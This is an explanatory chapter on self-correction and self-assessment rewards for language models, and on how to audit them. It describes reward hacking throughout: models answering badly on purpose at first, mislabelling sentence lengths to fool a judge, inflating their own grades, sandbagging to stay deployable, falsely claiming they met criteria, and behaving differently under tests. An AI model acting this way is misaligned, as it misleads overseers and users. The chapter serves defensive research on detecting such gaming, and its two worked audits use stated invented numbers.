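A model that can judge its work should also be able to correct it. Training a model to correct its work creates a similar problem, because a poor first attempt leaves more room for improvement.

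The standard early method is SCoRe, from Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answers a question, reads an instruction saying that its answer may contain an error, and answers again. Each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong (r₁ and r₂), and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), with α = 10. Adding everything up gives these totals:

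| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

If training reinforced both answers with this total, a model that knew the right answer would get the most reward by saving it for the second attempt. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by rewarding the first answer with only r₁ and the second with r₂ plus the bonus.

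The danger grows with the share of the later reward that flows back to the first attempt. If that share is γ, the first attempt's total is

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂.

When γα exceeds 1, a wrong first answer raises the total reward if the model can still get the second one right. With α = 10, this happens once γ, the share of the later reward passed back, is just over a tenth. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, so γα was below 1, and saw the opposite failure, in which the model gave its best answer first and then hardly changed it.

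They had seen the same collapse when they used ordinary training to have a model answer twice, and the bonus was one of their two remedies. The other was a preliminary stage that trained only the second answer for correctness and penalized the first for moving away from the original model's answers. This penalty also limits deliberate failure on the first answer, since deliberately bad answers would differ from the original model's.

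After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.0% on its first attempt at mathematics problems and 64.4% on its second. The same model trained on single answers scored 61.8% on its first attempt, so SCoRe lowered first-attempt accuracy by nearly two points in exchange for a better second attempt. On programming problems, SCoRe training raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's second-attempt accuracy from 56.7% to 64.6% but lowered its first-attempt accuracy from 53.7% to 52.4%. The drop is small, but it makes the reported gain between attempts look slightly larger, so developers should report first-attempt accuracy alongside the improvement.

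*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) later observed this failure directly in a model trained with the reward (r₂ − r₁) + γr₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second answers and γ sets how much the first score counts. With γ = 0, the model often learned to give a worse first answer to widen the gap. With γ = 1, the first score cancels out, and the two answers became so alike that the model did not learn to correct itself. A value between 0 and 1 weakens the incentive to give a worse first answer but does not remove it, because doing so still raises the reward if the second answer stays the same.

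Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, put the model's own judgment between the two attempts. The model answers, checks its answer, and writes a new one only if it has judged the first to be wrong. Each answer earns 1 for being right, and each check earns 1 for being accurate. Their experiments show what happens when a developer leaves out part of this scheme:

- With no reward for the first answer, the model wrote arbitrary answers, called them wrong, and collected the reward for an accurate check.
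- With a reward only for the last output, the model called every answer correct.
- With later rewards flowing back to the check, the model called every answer wrong, because this gave it another attempt.

In the first experiment on this list, accuracy after revision rose normally, so a developer who watched only the final answers would have missed the problem.

With a separate reward for each step, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to check its answers to mathematics problems without its first answers getting worse. It got 62.2% of its first answers right, compared with 61.6% after training on single answers, and it got 65.2% of its final answers right. Its accuracy in judging its own answers rose from 30.3% to 81.7%, although it still accepted about a third of its wrong answers.

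Two other studies protect the first attempt in different ways. *Progress-SQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, gives a smaller reward for each later correction. When the researchers removed this decay, late corrections received as much reward as early ones, and the model came to rely on long sequences of corrections. It then did much worse on the test, which allowed only one attempt. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write the code behind a chart, includes a stage that treats the first attempt as fixed text and trains only on the second. First attempts improved anyway because both attempts come from the same weights, but in other settings this sharing could make first attempts worse.

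The reward in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) is carefully designed but only narrowly avoids encouraging deliberate errors. A model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, judges whether the answer proposed in the objection is right, and then gives a final answer. It earns 1 for a correct first answer, 0.4 for a correct judgment and 1 for a correct final answer, which doubles to 2 if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. Keeping a correct answer therefore earns up to 2.4. Correcting a wrong one also earns up to 2.4 if the objection was wrong, but only up to 1.4 if it was right. A deliberate error can thus at best tie with a serious attempt, but it would earn more on some questions if the multiplier were above 2.

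Abbasloo and Cheng also leave the objections out of the training, so the model gets no reward for arguing weakly against itself. Across eleven strong challengers, their version of Qwen3-8B gave up its correct answers 25.3 percentage points less often than versions with ordinary training, with no loss of accuracy on first answers.

These experiments support giving every attempt full reward for its own correctness and not passing later rewards back to earlier steps. This only works if an outside grader can score every attempt, which is unusually easy in mathematics and code.

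### Confessions

A user's request often has requirements that no program can check. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking instead reports on its own compliance. After it answers, a system message asks it for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgment calls. A separate reward model scores only how honest and complete the confession is. That score trains only the confession and does not change the answer's reward.

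Without this separation, a model can earn more by ignoring an instruction and admitting it than by trying to follow it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of following a difficult instruction if it tries, and its report on a serious attempt is accurate 60% of the time. If it ignores the instruction and admits it, the report is always accurate. If the model gets one point for following the instruction and one for an accurate report, and is trained on the sum, trying earns 0.9 on average and ignoring the instruction earns 1. If the answer is trained only on its own reward, trying earns 0.3 and ignoring the instruction earns nothing, so the model has no reason to ignore the instruction just to make its report easier. The separation also protects honesty, because admitting a failure cannot lower the answer's reward.

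In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unreported would be higher, at 8.8% if half of the responses broke the rules. OpenAI attributes most of the misses to real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or errors the model had not noticed.

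In a more demanding experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its length, and the judge, which was bad at counting, often accepted the label. The judge's accuracy on the answers fell during training, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. The answers did not improve. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behavior rather than prevent it.

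Barak, Wu and colleagues explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) why the same weak judge could teach a model to cheat in its answer but be honest in its confession. If an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick earns more reward for the answer on average. A false denial in the confession might also fool the judge half of the time, but an honest admission can point to the evidence, which is easy to check. The honest admission earns more if the judge accepts it more than half of the time.

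The argument is weaker for subtle faults. If a judge would overlook a fault 99% of the time, admitting it earns more reward only if the judge accepts admissions more than 99% of the time. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) addresses the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows. An agent rewarded for true answers does best by saying what it believes, and this may hold even if the judge makes random mistakes. But if the judge always misses the same kind of fault, the model can learn that it never needs to mention that kind.

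Barak and colleagues found that after training, the model was much more likely to name its bad behavior as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or performing badly on purpose. The instructions said that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the failed confessions on this test, the model admitted to wrong answers but not to giving them to stay under the limit. This gap matters because a badly designed self-assessment reward would encourage deliberate underperformance.

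Even when the rewards are separate, training the confession can change the answers, because the same weights produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two more strictly by putting the reporting skill in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model does its main work. Training the adapter therefore cannot change the answers.

Even with an adapter, confession training can affect the model's behavior through developers' decisions. If developers choose between training checkpoints by confession accuracy, they may favor a model whose faults are easy to describe. If they penalize answers because of what the confessions admit, they again discourage honest confessions. They can avoid both problems by using confessions to find and fix faults in their training tasks, and by comparing task performance with that of a model trained without confessions.

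### When the model's own grade is the reward

In all the designs above, something outside the model's report determines how much reward the report earns. Without such a check, the model can set its own reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, study this as a form of wireheading, where an agent manipulates the measurement of its reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats pressed levers to stimulate their own brains.

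Their formal result concerns an agent whose reward depends on what a measurement shows, not on the true state of the world. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the result rests on three assumptions:

- Some action always produces the maximum reward of 1.
- Ordinary work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1.
- The manipulating action is always available.

An agent that manipulates the measurement at every step earns a total of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on future rewards. If it works honestly for one step, earning r, and then acts optimally, it earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so manipulation earns more whenever r is below 1, whatever the value of γ. For example, if honest work earns 0.8, the agent loses at least 0.2 with each honest step.

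A language model that sets its own reward easily meets these assumptions, because it only has to write a grade of 1. With that grade, a good answer gets the same reward as a bad one, so the theory predicts inflated grades but not necessarily worse answers.

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They compared three training conditions. In the first, the reward was an external score and the model did not grade itself. In the second, called Honest, the model also graded itself, but the reward ignored the grade. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

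When its own grade was the reward, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, both were about 0.20. The gap between average grade and accuracy reached about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat the task and the manipulation as separate sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral kept a skill it already had, since accuracy earned nothing in this condition.

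Not all of the inflation came from the incentive. In the Honest condition, the gap was still about 0.55 on summaries, though it was near zero or negative on the other two tasks. Part of this gap may come from the accuracy measure, ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference. A good summary in different words scores poorly, so a reasonable grade can look inflated. Despite its name, the Honest condition also didn't reward accurate grades. Training reinforced whatever grade the model happened to write next to a good answer. Ignoring a model's grade removes the incentive to inflate it, but teaching the model to grade itself well requires an outside check, as in DeepSeekMath-V2.

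Combining the model's own grade with an external score doesn't solve the problem. If its own grade makes up a tenth of the reward, the model still has good reason to do the task well, but it always earns more by giving itself full marks. Its grades would then carry no information, even if its answers were excellent.

A model's grade of its current work should count toward its reward only if something the model can't change checks that grade. A frozen copy of the model that reads the work in a separate context can do this, though it may miss errors it would make itself. The rule is hardest to follow on tasks such as summarization, where self-evaluation is most tempting because good external scores are scarce. Africa and Ting found the most inflation on these tasks. They also warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades even if it isn't rewarded for doing so, for example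 to influence whether its developers deploy it. Their experiments used two small models and did not test this.

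## Checking whether a better score means better self-knowledge

When training with one of these rewards raises a model's score, there are several possible explanations. Telling them apart requires comparing the trained model with the original and with a control, so the developer has to start the checks before training. Readers of a published result can use the same steps to see which comparisons the researchers made and which explanations remain open.

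### Before training

The developer first records what the original model does on a fixed set of test prompts:

- several sampled answers to each prompt, and the entropy of those answers
- accuracy at each level of difficulty
- answer length, number of claims, and how often the model abstains or breaks the required format
- the model's statements about itself, and the forecasts of an outside predictor

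The difficulty labels should not depend on the model being trained. If "hard" meant whatever that model gets wrong, its accuracy on hard questions would always be zero. For one set of math problems, Tan and colleagues based the labels on how often a different model, Llama 3.1 (8B), solved each problem.

It also helps to check how much of a behavior is specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the reliable variation as about 1 − (r/c)². Here r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of other models, and c is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given sampling noise. If r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share is about 56%. In their tests it ranged from about 4% for accuracy across academic subjects to about 97% for agents under pressure to break a company's policy. When models differ as little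 as they do in accuracy across subjects, a better self-prediction score can hardly reflect self-knowledge.

The developer should keep some kinds of behavior out of both training and development, and look at them only once, at the end. On Blandfort and Pawar's development data, models' answers seemed to fit their own behavior better than other models' behavior, mainly on two evaluations. On the test data, that advantage was −0.11 on one evaluation and 0.03 on the other.

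The control is a copy of the original model trained on the task reward alone, using the same prompts and number of steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make answers longer or less varied, and without a control the developer would blame the self-assessment reward for these changes. A developer who fine-tunes on records has no task reward, but can train the control on the same questions with another model's answers.

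### During training

Checking only at the end of training wastes computing time if the model starts gaming the reward early. To find when gaming starts, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a language-model judge. They added a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself, and logged the score with and without the bonus. They defined the start of gaming as the first step where the smoothed gap between the two scores and the smoothed share of high-scoring answers with the feature both crossed a threshold. Depending on the feature and the task, gaming began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a short pilot run can't show that a reward is safe.

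A self-assessment reward is easy to log this way because it has separate parts. The developer can plot correctness separately from the self-assessment term, and count how many of the highest-rewarded answers are abstentions or wrong answers with confidence near zero. If the self-assessment term and that count rise together while correctness stalls, the run needs attention even if the total reward looks good.

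The tests have to cover the training task, because a general test can miss worse performance on it. Wang and colleagues' self-praising model scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, the skill it had trained on, while a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general test scored by a language model, the self-praising model did slightly better, 10.5 to 8.5.

Other monitors look for suspicious behavior directly. *RH-Detect* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge that reads a transcript and estimates, from 0 to 100, how likely a user is to want it flagged as reward hacking. Its definition of reward hacking includes sandbagging, so it is relevant to deliberate failure. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of reward hacking often appear in a model's activations before they appear in its final output, but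 it covered only one benchmark and a few model families.

### After training

After training, the developer measures the model's behavior again, scores the model's statements against the new behavior, and compares everything on the earlier list with the control.

Counting abstentions takes some care because a model can decline to answer in many ways. Tan and colleagues had two language models sort answers into three groups: attempts, claims that the question lacked the necessary information, and other refusals. When a model's output was unreadable, they asked it again for its final answer so that a formatting failure would not count as a wrong answer.

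If a judge graded the answers, the developer should have them graded again under stricter instructions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed during training that its responses met the grading criteria, even when the requested derivation was missing. The judge could give these responses high scores. The researchers searched for such claims by keyword and regraded the responses they found. The second judge gave no credit for claims alone and had to quote supporting text for each criterion. On the smaller final test sets, the researchers regraded every response, which also catches claims that a keyword search would miss.

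### Separating knowledge from change

The outside predictor has to be good, but a good one can be very simple. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own internal activations. In one, the label described whether a model leaned toward a fact it knew or toward a false statement in the prompt. The paper trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of just two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome". Embeddings are the numbers that represent words before the model's layers process them. On one version of the task, the classifier was right 50% of the time for Llama 3-70B and 57% for Gemma 3-27B, while the models themselves were right 46% and 48% of the time. An auditor can train a similar classifier on the trained model's new answers. If it is as accurate as the model's self-predictions,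 those predictions do not require self-knowledge.

A second capable model trained on the trained model's new answers is a stronger baseline, but training it takes a lot of compute. A simpler comparison needs no training. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models judge the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at which a sentence was written. It compared the model that had just written the sentence, the same model reading the sentence as an outsider, and a different model. The model that wrote the sentence has an advantage only if it judges the temperature more accurately than both readers. Blandfort and Pawar similarly scored each model's predictions against every model's behavior. The predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior.

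The developer should also score the trained model's statements against the old behavior, and report results separately for the prompts where the behavior changed. Scoring the original model's statements against the new behavior helps too. If those statements fit the new behavior much better than the old, the behavior has moved toward the statements.

For yes-or-no statements, the developer should report accuracy separately for each answer, because a model that always gives the same reply can look accurate overall.

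The last test is transfer to kinds of behavior outside the training data. *Introspective Coupling* trained Qwen3-8B to explain its answers to multiple-choice questions while also training it to answer nonsense questions without explaining its answers. The model then explained its answers to those nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time, and its answers to new ones 79.8% of the time. A model trained without the nonsense questions could explain these answers only at chance. Because the behavior was new, general knowledge of how models behave could not have helped. However, the nonsense questions shared a format with the ones the model had learned to explain, so this is transfer to new content rather than to a new kind of behavior. Blandfort and Pawar found no broad gains on new kinds of behavior.

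A model's statement about itself may be accurate but come from the wrong source. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a machine's statement about itself is evidence for its content only if the statement is about that machine and connected to the state it reports. If the statement is connected to the training data instead, it is evidence about the training data.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, propose a test for that connection. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with random preferences over five attributes, such as a washing machine's noise and price, but never trained it to report those preferences. At an early checkpoint, the choices already matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but the reports hardly matched the choices (0.25). At a later checkpoint, the correlations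 were 0.92 and 0.83. So a model can act on a preference before it can report it, and an early audit may miss self-knowledge that appears later.

Starting from these two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models and estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in models with accurate reports (average similarity 0.34) than in the others (0.08). This method works without reading the reports, but it requires access to the weights, and they tried it only on this kind of task.

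### A worked audit of self-prediction

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a writing assistant to predict properties of its own answers and tests it on 400 prompts.

| Measurement | Original model | Control (task reward only) | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction, scored on current behavior | 45% | 46% | 70% |
| Outside predictor | 40% | 42% | 58% |
| Entropy of answers | 1.8 bits | 1.7 bits | 1.1 bits |
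| Self-prediction, kinds of behavior outside the training data | 44% | 44% | 47% |
| Outside predictor, the same kinds | 41% | 41% | 45% |

The model's self-prediction score rose by 25 points and the outside predictor's by 18, so at most 7 points of the gain are self-specific. This upper bound assumes that a stronger outside predictor would have gained at least as much. The control hardly changed, so the loss of variety came from the self-prediction reward, not from training in general.

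Scoring each model's predictions against both sets of answers gives a second estimate.

| Predictions | Original model's answers | Trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's | 45% | 60% |
| Trained model's | 50% | 70% |

The original model's predictions, made before training, match the new answers 60% of the time. Using the trained model's predictions instead raises the match rate by 10 points on the new answers and by 5 on the old ones. Better predictions therefore account for 5 to 10 points of the gain, depending on which answers the developer uses, which is consistent with the estimate of 7.

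A second model, trained on the trained model's new answers, predicts them correctly 66% of the time, only 4 points below the trained model itself. On kinds of behavior outside the training data, the second model gained more than the trained model did, so there is no evidence of transfer.

The 7 points could also be noise. With 400 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the four measurements were independent, the standard error of their combined difference would be about 4.9 points, so 7 points is less than 1.5 standard errors. Using 4,000 prompts would cut the error to about 1.5 points. Because the measurements share prompts, the developer can estimate the error better by resampling prompts and recomputing the difference each time.

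The developer can still truthfully say that the model predicts its answers correctly 70% of the time. An auditor could predict 58% of them without asking the model, so asking now adds 12 points, up from 5. But most of the 25-point gain comes from a change in how the assistant writes, and readers who liked its variety may not want that change.

### A worked audit of confidence

This example is also invented. The test has 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones. The control gets 80% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, and always states 90% confidence. The trained model also gets 80% of the easy questions right, but states 80% confidence on them. It gives up on half of the hard questions, stating 0% confidence, and tries the other half, stating 30% confidence and getting 30% right. The last column shows a model with the control's accuracy and honest confidence.

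| Measurement | Control | Trained model | Honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, all questions | 60% | 54% | 60% |
| Accuracy, hard questions | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Average reward, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Average reward, k = 2 | −0.06 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The trained model beats the control on every confidence measure. Its ranking score is even higher than the honest model's, because deliberately wrong answers are easy to rank last. Coverage at 20% risk is 60% for both the trained and the honest model, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Overall accuracy fell by only 6 points, which a developer might accept in exchange for better calibration. But accuracy on hard questions halved, and the control would get about 60 of the 200 abandoned questions right.

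The last two rows help explain why. If the developer trained with k = 2, the model received more reward than an honest model would, so it was gaming the reward. With k = 1 it received less, which suggests a fault in the optimization. The model that Tan and colleagues trained on BigMath with the logarithmic score alone got almost nothing right but had an ECE of only 0.005.

### Symptoms and checks

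| Form of gaming | Symptom | Check that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving more uniformly | Entropy falls and the outside predictor improves | Entropy against the control; subtract the outside predictor's gain |
| Acting out its own statements | Behavior moves toward what the model already said | Score the original statements against the new behavior |
| Answering wrongly on purpose | ECE falls and confidence-0 answers increase | Accuracy by difficulty against the control |
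| Refusing too much | Fewer wrong answers, more abstentions | Share of the refused questions that the control gets right |
| Making only safe or vague claims | Precision rises, with less detail or coverage | Count right claims, required facts and level of detail |
| Always stating the same confidence | ECE near zero, few distinct numbers | Ranking score; the refinement part of the Brier score |
| Stating random confidence | Many distinct numbers, no better ranking | Ask for confidence in the same answer several times |
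| Weakening the first attempt | Larger improvement between attempts | First-attempt accuracy against the control |
| Praising its own work | Grades rise but the work does not improve | Regrade with no credit for claims alone |

A symptom such as more abstentions or lower entropy doesn't prove gaming on its own. Abstentions should rise if the original model guessed too often, and lower entropy is good if the lost variety consisted of mistakes. The change is a problem only if it makes the answers worse for users.

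### What the checks miss

All these checks rely on behavior measured in tests. If a model recognizes a test and behaves differently, its statements can match its measured behavior perfectly while both mislead the developer. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect this. Several frontier models never showed the harmful behavior in some of their tests, which could mean that the models don't misbehave or that they recognized the tests. Prompts from real use make a test harder to recognize, and Karvonen and colleagues took most of theirs from recorded conversations with users. Consistently good behavior also makes self-knowledge hard to test, because a model that refuses nearly every harmful request can predict "my answer would not change" each time and be right without any self-knowledge.

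A weak outside predictor makes a model look more self-aware than it is, and there is no proof that any predictor is strong enough. Giving the predictor access to the model's internals may not solve this. Karvonen and colleagues gave strong models three tools for reading another model's activations and asked them to predict how editing a prompt would change its behavior. None of the tools improved on predictions from the transcript alone. It is safest to build several outside predictors, including an input-only classifier and a second model trained on the new answers, and compare the model with the best one.

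Small changes are hard to see in one round of training. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52% in how often a model does something, at two standard errors, takes about 5,000 samples from each model. But small changes add up. If each round removes 2% of the entropy in a model's answers, 20 rounds remove about a third of it, though no single round would look alarming. Evaluators should therefore compare each new version's answers with the original model's stored answers as well as with the previous version's.
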